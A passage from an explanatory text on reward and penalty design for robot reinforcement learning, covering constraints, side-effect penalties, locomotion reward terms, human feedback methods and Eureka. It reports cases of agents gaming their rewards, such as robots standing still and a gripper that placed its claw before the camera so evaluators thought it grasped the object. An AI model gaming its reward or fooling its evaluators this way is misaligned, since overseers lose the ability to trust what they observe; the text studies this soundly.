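When speed was a reward, the robot often refused to walk sideways over the stairs, because standing still kept it within its limits and lost it only the reward for moving. Making speed a constraint turned standing still into a violation, so the robot tried harder and exceeded the torque limit more than three times as often. The results in the last column are poor because one style rule required a level body, and a robot can't climb a platform without tilting. In these tests, motion-capture cameras tracked the robot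 so that it had an accurate map of the obstacles.

The follow-up, *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024), replaced the map with a depth camera on the robot. To keep rewards from going negative, the team used an alive bonus of 0.5 and replaced any negative total with zero. Solo-12 climbed a 40-centimetre step, one and a half times its standing height, in 85% of attempts, leapt a 35-centimetre gap in 70%, and crawled under a low obstacle every time. In simulation, a version that had no constraints while learning to use the camera got further along the courses, but it broke the limits so often that the team considered it unsuitable for the physical robot.

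The robot stayed within its torque limits but still damaged its equipment. The motors probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which the researchers think harmed the batteries over the course of the tests. Nobody had anticipated the problem, so neither the simulator nor the list of constraints included it. Constraints, like penalties, only cover harms that someone has thought of in advance.

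Researchers have since gone further in using limits to specify the task itself. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), Yu Ishihara and colleagues replaced the reward function entirely with constraints, using multipliers to balance them. With this method, a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs learned to stand up, a movement that was hard to obtain with hand-designed rewards.

### Penalizing side effects

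Another approach tries to cover harms that nobody has listed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is on its fastest route. A designer could penalize any large change to the surroundings instead of listing broken vases, spilled paint and scratched floors one by one. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring how many situations the robot has made harder to reach. The robot is then penalized more for breaking a vase, which it cannot restore, than for opening a door, which it can close. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead measured how much an action changes the robot's ability to earn other, unrelated rewards.

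Such measures commonly compare the result of an action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so doing nothing carries no penalty. Suppose a careful delivery earns 10 and has a side-effect score of 3, while a careless one earns 12 and scores 3.5. The careful delivery beats the careless one only if the penalty weight is above 4, and it beats doing nothing only if the weight is below 3.33. As with the middle one of the three gaits, no weight makes the careful delivery the best choice, so the robot is either careless or idle. A constraint could help, but the designer would have to know what side-effect score is acceptable, and these scores have no physical units.

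### Learning punishment separately

Lipton and colleagues' fear model has its own network and its own memory for danger. Animals may have something similar. This would be consistent with Estes's later view that reward and punishment are symmetrical, since symmetrical systems can still be separate.

Dopamine neurons fire only a few times per second at rest, so they have little room to signal a worse-than-expected outcome by firing less. Other cells appear to do part of this signaling. In 2007, Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka reported that neurons in the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, became more active in monkeys when an expected reward failed to appear. Stimulating this region inhibited dopamine neurons. Two years later, they found that some dopamine neurons also fire in response to cues that predict an unpleasant puff of air, so the brain does not divide reward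 and punishment cleanly between two sets of neurons.

Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour asked whether a separate system would help a machine even though a computer has no trouble with negative numbers. Their MaxPain algorithm (2017) learns two tables. One is ordinary Q-learning for rewards. The other predicts pain, and its update assumes that the robot will do the most painful thing available from then on:

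Q_p(s, a) ← Q_p(s, a) + α [p + γ max Q_p(s′, a′) − Q_p(s, a)]

Here p is the size of the punishment, as a positive number. The robot chooses actions by weighing the predicted reward against the predicted pain.

This matters because ordinary Q-learning assumes perfect behaviour after the next step. Suppose a robot can reach a charger worth 10 in four moves along the edge of a stairwell or in six moves along an inner path. With γ = 0.9, the first move has a reward value of 7.29 on the edge route and 5.90 on the inner path. Q-learning chooses the edge because it assumes the robot will never make the mistake that leads to a fall. The pain table assigns a fall a pain of 10. After the first move along the edge, the robot is one bad move from falling, so the predicted pain is 9. On the inner path it is three bad moves away, so the predicted pain is 7.29. Subtracting pain from reward gives −1.71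 for the edge and −1.39 for the inner path, so the robot takes the inner path.

Elfwing and Seymour tested the separate pain predictions on a grid and on a version of a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. The predictions improved early learning and made it much safer. Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe later extended the method to neural networks and used it to steer a wheeled robot through a maze. Penalty size is still a problem, because the designer has to decide how much weight to give the pain prediction. If the weight is too large, the inner path also looks too dangerous.

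In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (2017), Nicolás Navarro-Guerrero, Robert Lowe and Stefan Wermter trained a robot arm to reach for targets while a pain-like signal reflected the arm's physical limits. They could give this signal to the network as part of the state or use it as a punishment in the reward.

When the network received the pain-like signal as an input, the arm reached more accurately, needed fewer movements, received less of the signal and depended less on the network's random starting weights. Ordinary punishment made all the relevant measures worse. A likely reason is that the network can use an input to locate danger before it acts, while a punishment only lowers a score afterwards. The experiments covered one kind of task, so they do not show that punishment is harmful in general, and the walking robots above learned well with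 penalties for torque.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025), Pranav Mahajan and colleagues examined how much weight fear should have by simulating learners with a separate fear system that biased them against dangerous actions. A strong, fixed bias kept the learner safe but could stop it from finding rewards. Learners did better when the bias was strong while outcomes were uncertain and weaker afterwards. This flexible bias fitted how people behaved in virtual reality when they chose between approaching and withdrawing from objects, some of which gave them a painful shock.

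## How walking robots are rewarded and penalised, 2018 to 2026

In the simulations by Mahajan and colleagues, learners did best when fear was strong at first and faded later. Engineers who train walking robots usually do the reverse, starting with weak penalties and strengthening them as the robot improves, because a robot that faces the full penalties from the start often learns to stand still. Weak early penalties are safe because the robot learns in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

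### A reward function with 23 terms

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained simulated robots to follow speed and turning commands in order to improve the design of the robots' bodies. They used one reward function for 50 different robots (15 with four legs, 31 with two and 4 with six). The function averages the joint terms over all joints and adjusts for size and mass, so nobody had to retune the weights for each robot.

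Two terms reward the robot for following its commands:

2 × exp(−(speed error)²/0.25) + 1 × exp(−(turning error)²/0.25)

Each exponential is 1 when the error is zero and falls to 0.37 when the error reaches 0.5 metres per second or 0.5 radians per second. Two more terms are alive bonuses of 0.05 each. The other 19 terms are penalties. The robot loses reward when its body bounces, tilts or sinks, and for the torque, power, speed and acceleration of its joints. It also loses reward for abrupt changes in its motor commands, collisions between its own parts, and feet that slip or land too soon after leaving the ground.

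The program combines the terms like this:

r = max(tracking + c × (0.05 − penalties), 0) + 0.05c

The factor c rises from 0 to 1 as the robots perform better, which phases in the penalties. The max keeps most of the reward from falling below zero. The program multiplies every weight by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so the figures below are rewards per second.

For example, the table compares three robots commanded to walk forwards at 1 metre per second without turning. One stands still, one walks roughly and one walks smoothly. The comparison uses only five of the penalties. The weights are real, but the movements are hypothetical. The rough walker misses the commanded speed by 0.2 metres per second and the commanded turning rate by 0.25 radians per second. The smooth walker misses each by 0.1.

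| Term | Standing | Rough walk | Smooth walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Following the commanded turn | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Vertical speed: 2 × (0, 0.4 or 0.1 m/s)² | 0 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| Tilt: 10 × (0, 0.2 or 0.1 radians)² | 0 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Joint torque: 0.0004 × (5, 20 or 10 newton metres)² | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Joint acceleration: 0.000005 × (0, 300 or 100 rad/s²)² | 0 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
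| Change in motor command: 3 × (0, 0.6 or 0.2)² | 0 | −1.08 | −0.12 |
| Both alive bonuses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Reward early in training (c = 0)** | 1.04 | 2.48 | 2.88 |
| **Reward late in training (c = 1)** | 1.13 | 0.17 | 2.65 |

The standing robot gets the full reward for turning because the command was not to turn. Early in training, even the rough walker earns more than twice as much as the standing robot, but late in training it earns less than a sixth as much. They earn the same when c is about 0.6, so a robot that starts out walking roughly has until then to become smoother.

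### Why designers add so many penalties

A robot rewarded only for following commands may follow them in strange ways. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which teams controlled a simulated human body with 19 muscles and a prosthetic leg. The official reward for each step was 10, minus the squared error in velocity and a very small penalty for muscle effort.

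The second-place team trained two policies that both averaged about 9,950 points out of 10,000. One turned around in its first few steps and then walked backwards. The other hopped on its healthy leg and used the prosthetic one for balance. The team thought the reward was probably responsible, since people in the real world get no reward for keeping a constant speed.

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) tested training without penalties on Solo12, a light four-legged robot that later learned to climb stairs under constraints. In simulation, a policy trained only to follow the commanded velocity did so very well, but its average reward was very low when the researchers included the penalties.

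Each penalty also takes something away from the main task. Aractingi and colleagues tried several weights for a penalty on the power lost to heat and friction in the motors, and tested the policies at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second:

| Weight of the power penalty | Power (watts) | Error in velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
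| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

A weight of 3 saved 38% of the power and added about 6 centimetres per second to the error. The team considered weights of 3 to 4 attractive and reported that training failed with weights above 10. They also trained policies with the more common separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, which used 15.5 watts and had an error of 0.122. The policy with a power weight of 1 did better on both measures. A single weight was also easier to tune than three weights in different units.

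### The robot that learned to stand still

In the prosthetics competition, the target speed at the start was 1.25 metres per second. A body that stood still lost only 1.25², or about 1.56, of the 10 points available at each time step, and kept 8.44. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that his agents settled on standing still.

He multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Standing still when the target was the initial speed then earned 10 − 12 = −2 per step, while walking at the right speed still earned 10. He also added penalties for faults such as straight knees and crossed legs, and limited their sum to 9. He avoided extra positive rewards because agents in his trials had optimised for those instead of the official score.

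The episode ends when the pelvis drops below 60 centimetres, so a negative reward for standing could have taught the agents to fall at once to avoid further penalties. Instead they learned to walk, and the final agent averaged 9,938 points.

The team in sixth place used two reward functions in turn. For the first seven hours of training, the reward was 1 minus the ratio of the squared velocity error to the squared target speed, which gives 0 for standing still and 1 for matching the target velocity exactly, whatever the target speed. After that, the team rescaled official rewards between 9.5 and 10 to between 0 and 1, and replaced anything lower with −1. In the team's tests, this raised the average score from 8,355 to 9,098 and reduced falls from 36% to 21% of episodes.

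Aractingi and colleagues had the same trouble with Solo12. The robot learned to ignore the reward for following the command and stood still, which satisfied several penalties at once. They adopted a remedy from Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, who had trained the four-legged robot ANYmal in 2019:

r = r_velocity − k × r_penalties

The factor k starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1, which increases the penalties during training. The robot first learns to follow the commanded velocity in any way it can, and the penalties then refine its walk. In three training runs of each version, policies trained without this schedule learned more slowly, varied more between runs and reached a lower final reward. They kept their penalties small but followed the commanded velocity poorly.

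Aractingi and colleagues increase k steadily during training, whereas Bohlinger and Peters adjust it according to performance. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) also use performance in *GeCCo*, which trains ANYmal to put its feet on chosen spots in a sequence of stages. A robot that completes at least ten stages in an episode moves up a level, and one that completes fewer than five moves down. The penalty for misplaced feet starts at zero and grows with the level. A penalty for moving the feet too fast applies only after a certain level.

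In the task Atanassov and colleagues studied, a penalty can discourage progress in another way. When the robot completes a stage, it receives new targets, so all the feet that were correctly placed are now in the wrong place. A penalty for wrong placement would therefore follow every success, so they suspend it for any foot that has not yet left its previous target.

A schedule changes what the robot learns first, but not which behaviour is best under the final reward. In the table above, smooth walking still earns more than standing when c is 1. If every penalty weight were six times as large, the smooth walker would earn 1.00 and the standing robot 1.08. A policy that had learned to walk during the early phase would then earn more by standing still.

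The penalties are often one of several things that get harder during training. In *Shape Your Body*, the factor c also widens the range of body shapes the policy has to control. Aractingi and colleagues, by contrast, found that it worked better to adjust the penalties and the simulation's random noise separately, and increased the noise more slowly.

### The floor at zero

A staggering robot can lose more in penalties than it earns for tracking, so without a floor on the reward, it could score higher by falling early. The floor raises negative rewards to zero, so falling early gains nothing. Bohlinger and Peters add one of the alive bonuses after applying the floor, so even the worst walker earns up to 0.05 per second for continuing.

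In their set-up, this matters most in the middle of training. There are no penalties to escape at c = 0. An episode initially ends when the body sinks below 80% of its normal height, but that limit drops to zero as c rises to 1, so by the end a robot on flat ground can lie down without ending the episode.

The disadvantage of the floor is that all sufficiently bad behaviour earns the same reward. The rough walker in the table would earn 0.05 at c = 1 whether its penalties were 50% larger or twice as large, so reducing them from the higher level to the lower would not increase its reward. The second reward function of the sixth-placed prosthetics team also has a flat region, where every velocity error above about 0.7 metres per second earns −1.

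A schedule largely avoids this problem. At c = 0.25, the same two rough walkers earn 1.60 and 1.30, so the learner gets a different reward for each while it still walks badly. The prosthetics team switched to its flat reward only after seven hours of training, when the policy had learned from a reward without a flat region.

The floor of zero on each step's reward can also favour concentrating penalties in one step. Suppose a robot earns 2.5 for tracking on each of two steps. If the penalty is 2.5 on both, its total reward is zero. If one violent movement brings a penalty of 5 on the first step and none on the second, the total penalty is the same, but the floor raises the first step's reward from −2.5 to zero, so the robot's total is 2.5. In principle, the floor therefore gives the robot less reason to avoid a single violent movement, which may be the event most likely to damage a real motor.

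### Putting the penalties off

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained ANYmal to reach a target position instead of following a set speed. A robot rewarded for keeping a constant speed loses reward if it slows down before a jump. ANYmal could choose its own path and pace because it was rewarded for being near the target only in the last second of a six-second episode. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout.

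The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run because of the discount factor. The reward at the end was the same whenever the robot set off, but penalties counted for less the later they came. Waiting doesn't help when the robot is given a commanded speed, because it loses the reward for moving while it waits.

For example, suppose the robot makes 50 decisions per second and γ is 0.99. Walking to the target takes two seconds, with a penalty of 0.01 per time step. Running takes one second, with a penalty of 0.025 per time step. The robot must arrive within five seconds.

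| Plan | Total penalty | Discounted penalty | Discounted penalty including stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at once, then wait at the target | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Wait 3 seconds, then walk | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Wait 4 seconds, then run | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Running late has the largest total penalty but the smallest discounted penalty. This is a poor result for a real robot, because discounting does not reduce the load on its battery and motors.

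Rudin and colleagues added a small stalling penalty that applies whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the value assumed in the last column, walking at once is the best of the three plans. A robot could still avoid the penalty by creeping along at slightly more than 0.1 metres per second, but it would be getting closer to the target.

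A reward that comes so late is also hard to find, so the team at first rewarded any movement towards the target. They removed this reward automatically once the robot earned half of the maximum for the task itself. Training was still less stable than with a commanded speed, and changing the random seed sometimes made a run fail.

In simulation, the team measured the hardest version of each obstacle that a policy could pass in at least 95% of attempts. A policy trained to follow a given speed managed stairs 22 centimetres high and gaps 15 centimetres wide. When training succeeded, the new policies managed stairs of 40 centimetres and gaps of 1.2 metres. The timing of the reward made a large difference. Policies given the same reward for closeness at every step, instead of only in the last second, managed stairs of only 20 centimetres and gaps of 65 centimetres.

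### Stopping in front of an obstacle

A robot can also walk well on open ground but stop at the first obstacle. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training a 90-centimetre-tall humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. With only the usual exponential reward for following a commanded velocity, a policy trained from scratch stopped in front of the hardest terrain to avoid falling, and further training did not change this.

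The reason is in their reward function, which gives a weight of 2 to following the commanded speed, 2 to following the commanded turn, and about 1.1 to staying upright. Suppose the command is 0.8 metres per second straight ahead and the speed term falls off as quickly as it does in *Shape Your Body*. A robot that stands upright in front of a beam then earns about 3.3, and one that walks across perfectly earns 5.1. If a fall ends the episode and the remaining time is the same either way, trying to cross is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 64%, and an untrained robot's chance on a narrow beam is far lower.

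A common solution is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal beyond the obstacle. Chen and colleagues ruled this out for the walking policy because their robot has no running estimate of its own position. Instead, they added a bonus of 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. In the example, crossing now earns 6.6 and standing still earns 3.3, so the chance of success needed to make crossing worthwhile falls to 49%. The robot can also cross the beam carefully, because it keeps the full bonus at speeds down to 0.24 metres per second.

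The finished system crossed stepping stones and a balance beam in 99.9% of simulated trials, and it crossed both on the physical robot. The system also includes a curriculum of increasingly difficult terrain, so these results don't show how much the bonus contributed.

The robot began hesitating again when the team taught it to decide when to vault or climb. A hand-designed reward for choosing the right skill made it either start a skill too early or never start one. Instead, the team rewarded it for reaching a point behind the obstacle and started some episodes on the far side, so that it collected this reward before it had ever crossed. They could use a target position at this stage because the policy never needed to observe it.

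### How cheap simulation changed the work

Designers found most of these weights by trial and error, and each trial now takes much less computing time. In the 2018 competition, a simulated step took between a tenth of a second and 20 minutes, according to Ljungström. He tested a few training settings for 24 hours each because a full search would have taken too long. The second-placed team used 130,000 processor-hours, while the seventh-placed team used only 100 because it guided the learner with recordings of human walking.

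Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once and trained a policy in about an hour. Bohlinger and Peters took seven to nine hours to train a policy for one type of robot. That training used a billion steps, which would take a single robot about 231 days. Their largest run, with all 50 robots, took two and a half days on one graphics card.

When a training run takes an hour, an engineer can change a reward weight and watch the result several times a day. But a complete search is impossible, because trying every combination of even three values for each of 23 weights would take 3²³ runs, or about 94 billion. Engineers therefore still rely on judgement to decide which weight to change, unless they use constraints with physical units or let a language model propose the reward terms.

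Training runs that take little compute also make it easier to add a penalty for each fault that appears, which may partly explain why the lists of penalties have grown so long. Each new penalty fixes a fault the designer has seen, but it also changes the balance between the others.

### Do the reward terms matter most on real hardware?

A walking robot's policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the difference between the target and actual angles into a torque. If the simulated motor responds faster or more strongly than the real one, a policy can earn a high reward in simulation but make the real robot fall over. Changing the reward weights does not correct the error in the simulated motor.

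Several well-known successes put their effort into modelling the robot's motors and dealing with delays. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network on data from ANYmal's real motors and used it in the simulator. According to Chen and colleagues, a later system, BeyondMimic, models the motors from physical principles and runs on the robot with very little delay. For their own humanoid, Chen and colleagues measured a camera delay of 30 to 60 milliseconds and reproduced it in training.

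In simulation experiments for *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters took a randomly altered humanoid and replaced only its controller gains, which set how strongly the joints react to an error. The return rose from 5.8 to 12.5 with the same policy and reward function.

Solo12 is the main counterexample, showing that a model of the motors' response is not always necessary. Aractingi and colleagues trained without one and randomized only the sensor readings and the controller gains. Their policies worked on the physical robot at the first attempt, indoors and on grass, pebbles and slopes. The researchers attribute this to the robot's light legs and fast motors, which behave almost as the simulator assumes, so the result may not carry over to a heavier machine with slower motors.

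The penalties partly compensate for an imperfect simulator. Rudin and colleagues say they needed several of them to transfer their policies to the real robot, including one on foot acceleration that reduces noise and possible damage from hard landings. Smooth, moderate movements also keep the motors away from the extremes, where a simulator is often least accurate. Stronger penalties might therefore make up for a worse motor model, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters more. Finding out would require varying both on the same robot, and the answer would probably differ between a light robot such as Solo12 and a heavy one such as ANYmal.

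## Rewards given by people and written by models, 2009 to 2026

Most of the rewards described so far are formulas that a designer wrote before training began. A person can also watch a robot and reward or punish it by pressing a button, as the operator of SNARC did in 1951. This method suits behaviour that is easy to recognize but hard to express as a formula. The learning program still needs a rule for interpreting each press.

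### Two readings of the same button

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes TAMER as assuming that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a) that rates each action in each state as −1, 0 or +1. The agent fits an estimate Ĥ to the trainer's feedback by supervised learning, then takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state.

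TAMER does not add up later rewards, so it behaves like a learner with a discount factor of zero. Such a learner had no reason to prefer the charger to the stairwell from the middle of the corridor. A human trainer solves this problem by punishing the first move toward the stairs. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that trainers already have a model of an action's long-term effect, so their feedback is neither sparse nor much delayed. But trainers also make mistakes and get tired.

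*Deep TAMER* (2017) used a deep network for Ĥ so that the program could learn from screen images. Nine people each played a bowling video game twice and then spent 15 minutes training an agent to play it. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. The trainers were not experts at the game, but the result shows that people can teach a skill beyond their own level if they can recognize a good attempt.

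James MacGlashan and colleagues questioned in 2017 whether trainers rate actions by a fixed standard. In their experiment, people who were training a virtual dog judged the same behaviour differently depending on how well the dog had done before. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as a comment on the current policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as reading feedback as an advantage instead of a reward. The update is the policy-gradient rule with the trainer's feedback f in place of the bracket G − b(s):

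θ ← θ + α f ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)

The two readings lead to different behavior when a trainer stops praising something the robot has already learned. Suppose a robot should drive to a ball. Its estimate Ĥ is 1 for driving to the ball and 0.4 for only turning toward it, which the trainer praised on some early tries. Once the robot drives to the ball reliably, the trainer stops pressing the button. If the program records each silence as a neutral 0 and moves its estimate halfway to 0, the estimate for driving falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, below the 0.4 for turning, so the robot goes back to turning. Under COACH, f = 0 changes nothing, so the robot keeps driving to the ball.

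COACH subtracts no baseline from the feedback, so a trainer who praises good and poor attempts alike adds only noise. Using COACH with more discriminating feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues taught a physical wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

### A loop made of praise

Neither method treats the trainer's feedback as a reward to accumulate over time. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people teach as if the learner treats feedback that way. They asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding and praise in between.

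Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every correct step and −0.5 for every step into or through the garden. A dog that starts at the lower left of the grid can then walk in a loop:

| Step | Move | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | +0.5 |
| 3 | Right, along the path | +0.5 |
| 4 | Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| 5 | Down through the garden | −0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back onto the path | +0.5 |
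| | **One lap** | **+1.0** |

If the direct route into the house takes four praised steps, it earns 2 and ends the episode, while three laps earn 3. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 2.04 and going into the house is worth 1.72, so a dog that maximizes its return never goes in. A TAMER learner goes in because at every point on the path it picks the step that the trainer praises.

In the experiment, the feedback for these six steps added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. These answers suggest that most people expected dogs to take later rewards into account, which would give the dog a reason to keep circling.

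Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, roughly as in the table. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If each step on the path earns +0.5, pacing back and forth is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, far more than going into the house. TAMER also has trouble with this feedback, because steps toward and away from the house get the same score. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximizing dog.

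People might notice the problem if they trained one dog for longer, so in a second experiment 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved until the seventh day and walked the loop on the eighth. Feedback for the loop was still positive from 24 people, and the average across the group was +0.67. Praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but didn't disappear. The decline fits COACH's interpretation of feedback better than TAMER's.

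Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, added experiments in which people taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. Across all the experiments, people had a strong bias toward using rewards and punishments as signals of what was correct. A learner that shares this understanding treats each signal as evidence about the policy the teacher has in mind:

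P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

π* is the policy that the teacher may want, and the product runs over all the feedback so far. For example, suppose a dog considers "go to the house" and "stay on the path" equally likely. It then receives praise for walking along the path away from the house. If the chance of such praise is 0.1 under the first policy and 0.8 under the second, the probability of "stay on the path" rises from 50% to 89%.

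A trainer can stop a reward-maximizing learner from looping by rewarding only the arrival at the house or by punishing the garden more. If each step in the garden gives −1 instead of −0.5, the rewards over a lap add up to zero. Potential-based shaping makes the added rewards sum to zero over every possible loop when γ is 1. These participants trained imaginary dogs on a small grid, so the percentages may not carry over to people who train robots, but the same kind of mistake by researchers led the bicycle to circle its starting point.

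### Learning a reward from comparisons

Giving feedback on every action takes constant attention. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each step such that the clips people preferred had higher totals. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted totals for two clips, the assumed chance that a person prefers A is

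P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. At the same time, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on the predicted rewards, and the program picks clips of the robot's latest behaviour for people to compare. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

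If two clips have the same length, adding the same constant to every predicted reward raises both totals equally, so the formula gives the same probability. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether continuing an episode is worth more than ending it, which decided the outcome in the wolf example. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and removed the rules that ended the robots' episodes early.

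They also found that the comparisons had to continue during training. When they trained the reward network only on early comparisons, the agent playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons included no such play, so the network could not score it correctly.

New comparisons do not help if people misjudge what they see. People watched the simulated gripper in this work from a single camera angle. Dharna and colleagues recount that it learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. In a flat image, a claw in front of an object looks much like a claw around it, and moving into the line of sight is far easier than grasping. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

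Evaluators preferred clips in which the gripper's claw covered the object, so the reward network learned to score such images highly and the policy learned to produce them. This behaviour does not require any representation of the people watching. The reward was limited by what the evaluators could observe, since a person who could walk around the gripper would have seen the mistake at once.

### Experts who fit a reward to one learner

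Reinforcement learning experts also misjudge how a learner will use their rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts, found that 92% of them designed rewards by trial and error, and asked whether this process produces a reward that suits only the algorithm used to test it.

Booth and colleagues used a test task set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The true measure of success is the share of time the agent isn't hungry. In computer experiments, rewards that worked well with one learning algorithm or discount factor could work badly with another. The researchers then watched 30 experts design rewards for the task and found similar overfitting.

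Many of the experts rewarded each situation according to how good it was by itself, which can produce the wrong policy. Suppose being neither hungry nor thirsty earns 1, being hungry but not thirsty earns 0.8, and being thirsty earns 0. An agent that stays by the water earns close to 8 in ten steps. If a ten-step trip to the food leaves it neither hungry nor thirsty for three steps, hungry but not thirsty for four, and thirsty for three, it earns 3 + 3.2 + 0 = 6.2. The agent therefore earns more by never eating, although each reward reflects a reasonable preference.

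The experts had made much the same mistake as the people who praised a dog for standing on the path. The study used a toy problem, and nobody has measured how much the long lists of reward weights for walking robots depend on the algorithm engineers used while tuning them. But those engineers follow the same procedure as the experts, so a good result with one algorithm is weak evidence that their reward describes the task well.

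### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) handed the trial and error to a language model in *Eureka*. The system used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
3. The system trains a policy with each one in a fast parallel simulator and scores the result by a fixed measure of the task, such as the success rate.
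4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a record of how each of its terms and the task score changed during training.
5. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in all.

The record in step 4 helps to locate a fault. Suppose a reward for opening a door has one term for moving the hand toward the handle and another for turning the handle. The final score alone would show only that the door stayed shut. If the record shows that the first term rose while the second stayed at zero, the hand reached the handle but never turned it. GPT-4 can then increase the weight of the second term or rewrite it to reward a partial turn as well.

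Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers and pairs of human-like hands. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. The average improvement was 52% on a scale that compares both with a sparse reward for the task itself:

normalized score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

For example, if the task score is 10 with the sparse reward, 30 with the human reward and 40 with Eureka's, Eureka's normalized score is (40 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 1.5, an improvement of 50%.

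The researchers who created the tasks wrote the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for those rewards, which favoured them in the comparison. But each run of Eureka tried 80 reward functions and kept the best, while the human rewards did not get a comparable search in this study. A fairer comparison would give an engineer the same number of training runs. Eureka's rewards may also be overfitted in Booth and colleagues' sense, because the system selected them by their results with one algorithm.

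Eureka also needed people to define success. They wrote the task measure in step 3, and a loophole in it would carry over to whichever reward function the search selected. Eureka automated only the shaping of rewards toward that goal. It also produced a policy that made a simulated hand spin a pen continuously, using a curriculum that first taught the hand to turn the pen to given positions.

A reward that works in simulation can lead to movements that would break a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore told the language model to include safety in the reward it wrote. They then tested the trained policy in simulations with altered friction, mass and other physical properties to find the range of each in which the policy still worked. The language model used these ranges to choose how much to vary each property in a second round of training, which produced the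 policy for the physical robot.

On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than policies trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen variations in physics. Since the language model chose both the rewards and the variations, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewards. The same method also taught the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball. Stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4, so these results show what was possible in 2023 and 2024, not current limits.

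### Models that judge what a robot did

Eureka needs a task measure that a program can calculate, but whether a robot has obeyed a command such as "kneel" is easier to judge from an image. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can do this by scoring how well an image matches a description. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used such a score as the only reward for a simulated humanoid in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The humanoid learned to kneel and do the splits, but not to stand on one leg.

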